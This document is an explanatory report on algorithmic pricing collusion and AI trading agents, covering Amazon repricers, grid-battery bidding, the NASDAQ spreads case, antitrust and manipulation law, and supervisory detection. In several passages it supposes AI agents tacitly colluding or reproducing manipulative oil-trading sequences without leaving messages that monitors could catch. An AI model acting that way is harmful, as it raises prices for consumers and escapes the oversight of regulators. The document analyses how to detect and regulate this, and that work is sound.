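Automated pricing on Amazon initially increased competition. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) found that sellers who began using repricing software cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by almost 10%. Much of this software undercuts the cheapest serious rival, down to a minimum the seller sets.

Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. Sellers with daily cycles usually reset in the early hours of the morning, when they lose few sales by charging a high price.

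If both changes happened to the same product, its price would end up almost where it began (0.903 × 1.114 = 1.006). Musolff measured them in different sets of markets, so this is only a rough guide. But the software would appear to help buyers in a study of only the first change, and to hurt them in a study of only the second.

Failures in one repricing company's system helped to show that the resets caused rivals to raise their prices. The system sometimes became overloaded, mostly because of activity on unrelated products, and failed to carry out scheduled resets. Competitors' prices were about 1.2% higher on days when a reset went through than on days when it failed.

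The price cycles are real, but they don't confirm the simulations, because people chose these rules from a menu and the software did not have to learn them. Cycling was also still rare in Musolff's data, although the model predicts that it could spread and that average prices over a cycle could reach the monopoly level.

Automation does not always raise prices. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, studied nearly 2,400 Amazon product searches and found lower prices where algorithms were common and shoppers compared little. Their explanation is that algorithms can also learn to bid less for advertising, which lowers sellers' costs. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, Berman says that advertising matters more for products like toothpaste, while people compare products like electronics.

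### Batteries with the same bidding software

Grid batteries are the closest real-world case to AI trading agents. They buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, and their owners usually leave the bidding to software. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies Australia, where Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software is known.

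Batteries with the same software bid alike. They did so even more after July 2025, when the market began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held. Better public information can have this effect without collusion, so Eschenbaum also tested whether batteries gave up profit to protect other firms' batteries on the same software:

1. Estimate what a battery's stored energy would be worth if it kept the energy for later.
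2. Take capacity that the battery priced too high to sell, and move it down to the price level at which the market cleared.
3. Run the market's clearing rules again and calculate how every battery's profit changes.

Suppose the lower bid would have earned the battery's owner another $200 but cost other firms on the same software $260 by lowering the market price. An owner interested only in its own profit would have made the bid. Not making it makes sense only if the software gives each dollar of the other firms' profit a weight of at least 200/260, or about 0.77.

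Eschenbaum estimates this weight at close to 1 during the evening peak, but only where one provider ran roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Below 30%, there was no sign of the behaviour. Above 70%, a single owner held most of the capacity, so there were too few cases to test.

The checks are unusually good. Eschenbaum formed 500 artificial groups of batteries with different software, matched to the real groups in number and capacity, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did. The method also detected joint profit maximisation among batteries with the same owner, where it would be expected. The pattern came from bids submitted within fifteen minutes of delivery, when forecasts are accurate, so hindsight is unlikely to explain it.

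The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year. This estimate depends on the value of stored energy, which nobody can observe directly, though Eschenbaum calculates that errors in estimating that value would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. Bidding software was already widespread when the data began, so the study cannot compare conduct before and after its adoption. It also cannot show whether the providers designed the software to protect all their clients' profits. The result looks more like a common supplier coordinating its clients than rivals learning to punish one another.

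### NASDAQ's missing eighths

The main precedent from securities trading involved human dealers. In the early 1990s, NASDAQ dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, including Apple. If every quote is a multiple of 25 cents, the gap between the best buying and selling prices is at least 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would then lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap were 12.5 cents.

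There were several possible innocent explanations for the missing quotes. Round prices can make negotiation quicker, and thinly traded shares usually have wider spreads. Christie and Schultz tested both ideas, along with other influences on spreads, and found that none explained the missing quotes. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that they still had no conclusive proof of collusion. Richard Ketchum, a senior executive at the association that ran NASDAQ, told the newspaper that there were legitimate reasons for the spreads and called the study "slanderous".

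Another study, *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed this avoidance to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer as long as that dealer matches the best available price. A dealer that offers a better price then attracts few extra orders, so spreads can stay wide without collusion. Economists hired by the dealers' lawyers considered collusion "extraordinarily unlikely" given the market's structure, according to Cornerstone Research's *NASDAQ Market Makers Antitrust Litigation*.

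National newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a follow-up study, Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads fell by nearly 50%. The same happened in Apple stock on the next trading day. In Apple and Microsoft, for which the study had individual dealers' quotes, virtually all the dealers changed together.

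The innocent explanations could not easily account for this, because brokers' preference arrangements, the convenience of round prices and the ordinary costs of dealing were presumably much the same on 27 May as the day before. The dealers could also trade at about half the old spread, so their costs had not required the wider one.

The simultaneous change is weaker evidence of an agreement, because all the dealers could read the same newspapers and the threat of lawsuits might have led even innocent dealers to narrow their spreads. The sudden fall shows that spreads didn't have to be so wide, but it doesn't show how dealers had kept them that way.

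A second comparison did not depend on the publicity. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied shares that moved from NASDAQ to other exchanges. Spreads fell sharply and immediately for shares whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not for shares whose dealers had used both odd and even eighths. Since both groups changed exchange, the move alone does not explain the difference. Barclay was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers.

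SEC staff then spent more than eighteen months gathering evidence that no price study could provide. They reviewed thousands of hours of taped conversations and hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and took testimony from dozens of people. The SEC (1996) concluded that many dealers had coordinated their quotes, trades and trade reports, and its findings include a section on "pressure and harassment". It also found that avoiding odd eighths was a widely followed convention and "not the result of natural economic forces".

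The convention applied when the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices was 75 cents or more. A dealer quoting $40 and $40.75 therefore could not raise both prices by an eighth of a dollar. Traders told the SEC that this was the "professional" way to trade, and several had learned it from senior colleagues. An AI agent trained on these dealers' quotes could have learned the same habit without any conversation that someone could have recorded.

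The investigations led to new rules, which NASDAQ phased in from January 1997. As Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) explain, the most important change added the prices that dealers posted on private electronic networks to the public display of the best available prices. Regulators did not have to work out what each dealer had intended to make this change.

### Trading agents at the end of 2026

Small investors can already let AI agents trade in their accounts. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists several American services that began allowing this in 2026, including Public in March, Robinhood in May and Coinbase in June. Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. In June seven members of Congress asked the SEC how it would police such trading, partly because they feared that agents trained on similar data would all make the same trades.

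Large institutions are more cautious. St. Clair (2026) reported in November that traders consider agents that could replace them "a long way off", because agents might go rogue and human relationships still matter. The British survey described earlier also suggests caution, since very few respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Ordinary trading algorithms are common, but they mostly carry out narrow tasks people set for them.

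By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown that autonomous agents had colluded in a live financial market. This is only weak evidence that they do not collude, because few such agents have much freedom yet. Outsiders also usually cannot match orders to the agents that placed them, whereas Eschenbaum could match bids to software providers. Even for pricing algorithms in general, the CMA listed only two field studies in March 2026, one of German petrol and one of Amazon.

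### A before-and-after test for trading agents

A regulator could adapt these studies to trading agents. Suppose the shares in a group each have two main market makers, and these firms replace their human traders with agents at different times. The average spreads, in cents, might change like this:

| Market makers using agents | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.0 | 4.3 | +0.3 |
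| One | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 |
| Both | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |

Market conditions explain 0.3 of each change, so one agent adds 0.1 and two agents add 0.7. If the agents' effects were independent, two should add about 0.2. The other 0.5 comes from having both agents in the market, a pattern the German researchers also found in small markets. It could be collusion, but it could also come from fast agents reacting to each other as Brown and MacKay describe.

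Staggered adoption misleads if firms introduce agents where they already expect spreads to widen. A single rollout date set by a global head office for every share is safer than dates chosen share by share. The regulator should require firms to report these dates so that it does not have to infer them from behaviour. It also needs to watch for more than six months, a period that would have missed the rise in German margins and might have caught only the price war on Amazon.

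An outage is useful only if market turmoil did not cause it. The overloaded repricing system met this condition, as would a power cut at one firm's data centre. Other firms may also trade less until they know whether the fault will spread. The regulator should therefore compare the affected shares with similar shares over the same minutes.

Regulators could also order some firms to change their agents' models. Lee's laboratory results show that models start from different prices, so a new model can move prices for reasons unrelated to collusion. A firm that knows it is under investigation may also behave better for a while, as the NASDAQ dealers perhaps did. To separate these effects, regulators could choose firms at random and divide them into three groups. One would install a different model, another would restart the same model with its memory erased, and the third would receive the same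 notice but change nothing. If spreads fell after the memory was erased but not after the notice alone, something the agents had learned in the market was probably keeping spreads wide.

Comparison markets can be contaminated, because an agent that earns less in one share may move its money to another. Shares that the firms under study do not trade are safer comparisons if they normally respond to the same news. It is also worth copying Eschenbaum's checks that the test finds no effect among unrelated agents and a clear effect among agents with the same owner. If it finds no effect even among agents with the same owner, finding none between rivals is little evidence against collusion.

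The regulator also needs enough markets to detect an effect. If unrelated events typically change a share's spread by 20% in either direction, the regulator would need about 63 shares with the change and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% effect. Detecting an effect as large as the one at NASDAQ, where spreads fell by nearly half, would take only about three shares in each group.

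## What must be proved in law?

A regulator may show that trading agents earn collusive profits and still have no case against their owners. In the United States, firms break competition law by agreeing not to compete, and a trader breaks the traditional manipulation law by deliberately causing an artificial price. Agents that learned from their own past profits to compete less aggressively may have done neither. European law covers more conduct in both areas, but it also has gaps.

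### Agreement and parallel conduct

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. MLex (2026) gives the standard example of two petrol stations that raise their prices to the same level at nearly the same time. They break the law only if they are actively colluding, not if each is just watching the other.

Courts look for additional facts, called plus factors, before they infer an agreement from parallel conduct. The usual ones are a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings or exchanged plans.

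A trading agent that buys less than the most profitable amount today appears to act against its own interest. That might point to an agreement, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a firm acting alone could sensibly do the same if it expected its rival to respond to a larger order.

Courts also hesitate because they lack a good remedy. Eric Posner, a law professor whom MLex quotes, points out that a judge can hardly order a firm to set its prices without looking at any of the information it has. The difficulty is greater in a securities market, where traders need past prices to value the asset.

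Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, even without a formal agreement. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) describes the *Eturas* case, in which an online travel platform capped the discounts agencies could offer and announced the cap through its internal messaging system. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume the agencies knew of the cap, which made them liable even though they had not spoken to one another.

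This standard still depends on a person knowing about the conduct. Brambilla found no case in which an EU or national authority had penalised firms whose self-learning algorithms reached high prices without human coordination. Henrik Morch, a former European Commission competition official, expects such conduct to be hard to catch if nobody can trace it to human direction, according to Financier Worldwide's *Algorithmic collusion: antitrust enforcement* (2026).

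### Shared pricing software

In most of the American cases, the rivals use software from the same supplier, which gives plaintiffs a link between them that separately trained agents don't have. Two of the cases concern Cendyn, whose software recommends room prices to hotels.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, a case against Las Vegas hotels. Judge Carlos Bea wrote for the court that the plaintiffs had alleged only that the hotels independently bought licences for the same software. The plaintiffs wanted antitrust scrutiny whenever several competitors choose the same supplier and prices then rise. The court refused because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires the agreement itself to cause the restraint of trade, as Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust implications of algorithmic pricing* (2025) explains.

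In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026), the plaintiffs had alleged three things in particular:

- The hotels gave Cendyn current, non-public data on prices and occupancy.
- Cendyn used these data to recommend prices to their rivals.
- The hotels followed the recommendations at a high rate, which PYMNTS puts at about 90%.

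The trial court had dismissed the case because the plaintiffs never clearly alleged in their complaint that the software pooled the hotels' data (Holland & Knight, 2026). The appeals court ruled that the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed, but did not decide whether they were true or whether the software was unlawful.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, although Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit reinstates algorithmic price fixing claims against casino hotels*, see a possible conflict that the Supreme Court might resolve. By the time they appealed, the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped the claim that the hotels conspired with one another through Cendyn, so the Ninth Circuit did not have to rule on it.

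RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, settled with the US Department of Justice in November 2025. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025), but it accepted a monitor for three years. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that RealPage must stop using competitors' sensitive non-public information when it calculates rents and stop training its models on data from active leases.

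A federal judge has given final approval to settlements of about $360 million in a separate case brought by renters, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. The District of Columbia's lawsuit continues, but a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date. None of these settlements establishes that the software broke the law.

The RealPage settlement restricts the data a supplier may use but not the resulting prices. Two trading agents that learned from public prices to trade less aggressively would comply with every such data restriction.

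California went further with Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026. It prohibits firms from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, whether or not the data are public. The law could apply to a shared supplier that uses only public prices, but not to rivals that each build their own agent.

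New York passed a law specifically restricting rent-setting software, but a federal court has temporarily blocked part of it on constitutional grounds, as PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported in November. The state has asked the court to reconsider.

The UK's CMA warned firms in March 2026 that they may be breaking the law if they can reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told them that it does. The CMA also said it can act without proving any understanding between firms, by investigating a whole market and imposing remedies for the harm it finds.

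Code can help a defendant in these cases. Financier Worldwide describes a California lawsuit against Yardi, another supplier of rent-setting software, in which the court ruled for Yardi before trial. Yardi had produced its source code early, and the judge considered it critical in deciding whether the software used confidential data. Code can answer that question because somebody has to program a data feed, whereas a Q-learner can learn restraint without anyone programming it.

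### Artificial prices

Under the traditional US manipulation standard, the CFTC must prove that:

1. the defendant could influence the price
2. the price was artificial
3. the defendant caused it to be artificial
4. the defendant specifically intended to do so.

An artificial price is one that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand, so proving the second element requires knowing what price the fundamentals support. Suppose a contract trades at 100, and just before the close a trader who already owns many of these contracts bids 103, which raises the settlement price and earns the trader money. The bid moved the price towards the contract's value if the contract is worth 105, but away from it if the contract is worth 100. The bid and the profit are the same in both cases, so they alone cannot show whether the price was artificial.

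The CFTC lost a case of this kind in 2018. The trading firm DRW had made more than 2,500 bids for an interest-rate contract over eight months in 2011, many of them in the 15 minutes that determined the daily settlement price (Nasse, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018, *The CFTC and Market Manipulation*). Nobody accepted any of them. DRW knew that its bids raised the settlement price, and it profited from the contracts it already held.

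Judge Richard Sullivan nevertheless ruled for DRW, which believed the contract was worth more than DRW was bidding. The CFTC had offered no credible evidence of the contract's fair value. It argued that any price DRW deliberately influenced was artificial, but the judge held that this would turn two elements of manipulation into one. If others had thought the bids too high, they could have made money by selling to DRW.

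Other courts have taken a view closer to the CFTC's. Robins Kaplan's *Beyond Supply and Demand* quotes a ruling on the hedge fund Amaranth that "a legitimate transaction combined with improper motive is commodities manipulation." On that view, a regulator with good evidence of motive hardly needs to estimate the right price. This helps much more against a human trader, whose emails may reveal a motive, than against an agent that has learned from its profits.

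Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, argues that a price movement should never be enough to prove manipulation, because ordinary informed trading also moves prices. Pirrong defines manipulation as intentional conduct that causes prices to diverge from their competitive level, or that widens an existing divergence. When Dou and colleagues' agents collude, they widen the divergence by leaving the price further from the asset's value. Whether this counts as manipulation under Pirrong's definition depends on whether software can act intentionally.

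The CFTC can also use Rule 180.1, a fraud-based rule adopted in 2011. It covers intentional or reckless deception and does not require proof of an artificial price. In a 2015 case against the food company Kraft, a court held that the rule applies only to fraudulent conduct. An agent that quietly places smaller orders has deceived nobody in the usual sense, so the rule is better suited to false reports or to large orders that a trader plans to cancel.

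The EU's Market Abuse Regulation and the version the UK kept after Brexit allow regulators to act on effects without proving intent. A trade can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or to keep the price at an abnormal or artificial level. Traders have a defence if they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Criminal prosecutions generally require proof of intent.

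A regulator can apply the rule on misleading signals without estimating the right price. An agent that repeatedly places large orders and cancels them before they trade gives a misleading signal whatever the asset is worth. The rule is harder to apply to agents that merely trade too little, because a small order is not false. To act against these agents, a regulator would probably have to show that the price itself was abnormal, which again requires a benchmark.

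### The case against Parnon and Arcadia

The CFTC brought a manipulation case over oil trades made in early 2008, when economists were already arguing about whether speculators were driving up the price. The defendants were two traders, James Dyer and Nicholas Wildgoose, and the affiliated firms they traded for, Parnon Energy and two Arcadia companies. The case concerned oil at Cushing, Oklahoma, the delivery point for the main US crude oil futures contract.

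The CFTC's *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Parnon Energy Inc*, a complaint of May 2011, alleged that the traders carried out this plan in January 2008:

1. Buy 4.6 million barrels for delivery in February, about two-thirds of the 7 million that Dyer had predicted would be available at Cushing.
2. At the same time, buy February futures and sell March futures equivalent to 13.6 million barrels. This position gains if February oil becomes more expensive relative to March oil.
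3. Keep the physical oil until the February futures expire, so that other traders think supply is short, and sell the futures position at a profit.
4. Bet that March oil will fall relative to April oil, then suddenly sell all the physical oil.

The price differences moved as the traders wanted:

| January 2008 | Traders' position | Price difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | Start betting on February against March | February 24 cents above March |
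| 18th | Hold 4.6 million barrels and have sold most of the bet | February 65 cents above March |
| 24th | Have bet against March relative to April | March 42 cents above April |
| 25th | Sell the physical oil | March 24 cents above April |

The rise from 24 to 65 cents was worth about $5.6 million on a position of 13.6 million barrels. According to the CFTC, the traders repeated the plan in March with 6.3 million barrels. In total, they lost more than $15 million on physical oil and gained more than $50 million on futures and related contracts.

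In Econbrowser's *Oil price manipulation* (2011), James Hamilton pointed out that the CFTC alleged only a distorted price difference between delivery months, and that the oil price was falling during the trades in January. The CFTC therefore did not have to explain why oil was so expensive. News about Chinese demand tends to move the prices for neighbouring months together, so subtracting one price from the other removes most of its effect.

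The price difference between months also depends on fundamentals, though. The CFTC acknowledged that supply at Cushing was already low, and a real shortage also makes oil for immediate delivery more expensive. The defendants objected that the complaint lacked precise data on supply and demand, according to a summary by the legal database midpage. In April 2012, the court refused to dismiss the case.

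The CFTC's evidence was much stronger on what the traders planned. The firms owned no refinery and had no commercial use for the oil. In September 2007 Dyer had emailed colleagues about the money to be made if the market expected a shortage and somebody unexpectedly created a surplus. After the January sale, Wildgoose wrote that it had had "the desired effect". Between January 2006 and January 2011, the price for immediate delivery fell below the next month's price on the last day of the delivery-trading window only twice, both times when these traders sold.

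The price evidence was more mixed. On 18 March the price difference between April and May oil dropped from $1.45 to 92 cents while the traders still held a large share of the April oil. The CFTC called both figures artificial. Pirrong doubted that the agency could prove its charges, and Giberson, in *CFTC Files Oil Market Manipulation Case*, agreed that the prices did not always support its account.

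No court decided the point. In August 2014 the defendants agreed to a $13 million penalty, and the court order also limited Parnon's physical trading for three years (CFTC 2014). A private lawsuit led to a proposed settlement of another $16.5 million. The two amounts total less than the roughly $35 million the traders allegedly made, net of losses.

The CFTC had requested the firms' documents in April 2008, before its task force published its findings on speculators. It won the penalty in the same year that Singleton published one account of the boom and Kilian and Murphy published an opposing one. The CFTC did not have to settle that dispute because it had the traders' positions, their physical holdings and their plan. DRW's evidence showed that a trader thought the price was too low, whereas Wildgoose described the high price differences in March as "temporary".

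An AI agent could learn the same sequence of trades without writing any such email. An investigator would still have the agent's positions in both markets. If the firm had kept the agent's forecasts, the investigator could use them in place of the emails, and might find that the agent bought oil despite forecasting a loss on the sale.

Unusual trading alone would be much weaker evidence. *Assessing Market Manipulation Claims In Energy Markets* (Bredendiek, Leonard and Vasconcelos, 2025) reports that in a $55 million settlement with the commodity firm Trafigura in 2024, the CFTC alleged that Trafigura's purchases of fuel oil were "much larger than it had ever previously purchased". An AI agent's unusual trading could have an innocent explanation, such as retraining.

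### Four proposals for reform

Some lawyers would keep intent or agreement as the standard. Arman Oruc, who defends companies in antitrust cases, argues in Goodwin's *Regulators Consider a New Theory on Algorithmic Coordination* (2026) that firms often adopt pricing software innocently because it works well. Keeping the standard protects such firms and traders who are cautious because they fear losses, but independent agents could then collude without breaking the law. Oruc accepts that antitrust law may have no workable answer once agents make decisions without people.

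Others would treat the algorithm's conduct as the firm's own. The CMA has compared a firm's responsibility for its AI to an employer's responsibility for staff, though lawyers in Financier Worldwide doubt that this responsibility extends to price-fixing nobody could have foreseen. Brambilla also considers strict liability, which would hold a firm or developer responsible even if it was not at fault.

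If two human managers may lawfully keep prices high by watching each other, attributing the same behaviour by software to their firms does not by itself make it unlawful. Attribution is more useful when the conduct is already illegal, as when language models agree on a price in messages. In the Parnon case, the CFTC held the firms liable under a provision that covers the acts of any "agent, or other person" working for a company. No court has yet decided whether software can be an agent in that sense.

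Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law ban certain properties of pricing algorithms. Courts look for communication between human managers because they cannot observe the managers' strategies, but investigators can examine or test an algorithm's strategy directly. Harrington suggested that researchers train algorithms in simulated markets, identify properties that appear when prices are high but not when prices are competitive, and check that banning those properties would lower prices without preventing efficient pricing.

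Banning software that has a particular property is attractive because a firm could test its software before using it, but the property is hard to choose. A ban on punishing rivals would miss agents that are too cautious because of over-pruning bias, and might catch a seller that matches a price cut only to keep its customers. A ban on high calibrated regret would cover more cases, but the audit needs far more data than most markets can supply.

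Regulators could instead remedy the harm without finding anyone at fault, as the CMA can after a market investigation. The NASDAQ rules of 1997 are an earlier example. A regulator would still have to show that the market is working badly, but not which firm caused the problem or what an algorithm intended. This approach gives victims no damages and does little to deter firms.

The proposals differ most in how they treat agents that never shared data:

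| Proposal | A supplier pools rivals' secret data | Separate agents learn to punish | Agents are too cautious by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep intent or agreement | Covered if the firms knew | Not covered | Not covered |
| Attribute conduct to the firm | Covered | Only if tacit collusion becomes unlawful | Only if the law also covers mistakes |
| Ban algorithms that punish | Covered only if they punish | Covered | Not covered |
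| Remedy harm without fault | Covered | Covered | Covered |

When agents have learned restraint by themselves, changing the market's rules is the most practical option, because a regulator can do it without first deciding who, if anyone, is to blame. Penalties make more sense once a firm knows what its agent is doing and keeps using it.

### How supervisors look for misconduct

Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, has said the agency is building AI to police its markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). Other financial regulators use AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications (Davis, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, 4 December 2026). EU and UK rules require trading venues and brokers to look for suspicious orders and report them.

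Competition authorities have similar tools. The European Commission opened an investigation into tyre makers after using AI to search transcripts of their earnings calls for signs that they were signalling prices to one another. Financier Worldwide also reports that the UK government wants to let the CMA require a demonstration of an algorithm in operation, but the legislation is still to come.

The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and now extends leniency to firms that confess to exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Both measures work only if somebody knows about the collusion. Similarly, software that searches calls and messages can find only collusion that somebody has talked or written about. To detect agents that collude without messages, supervisors would need the order logs and direct tests described earlier.
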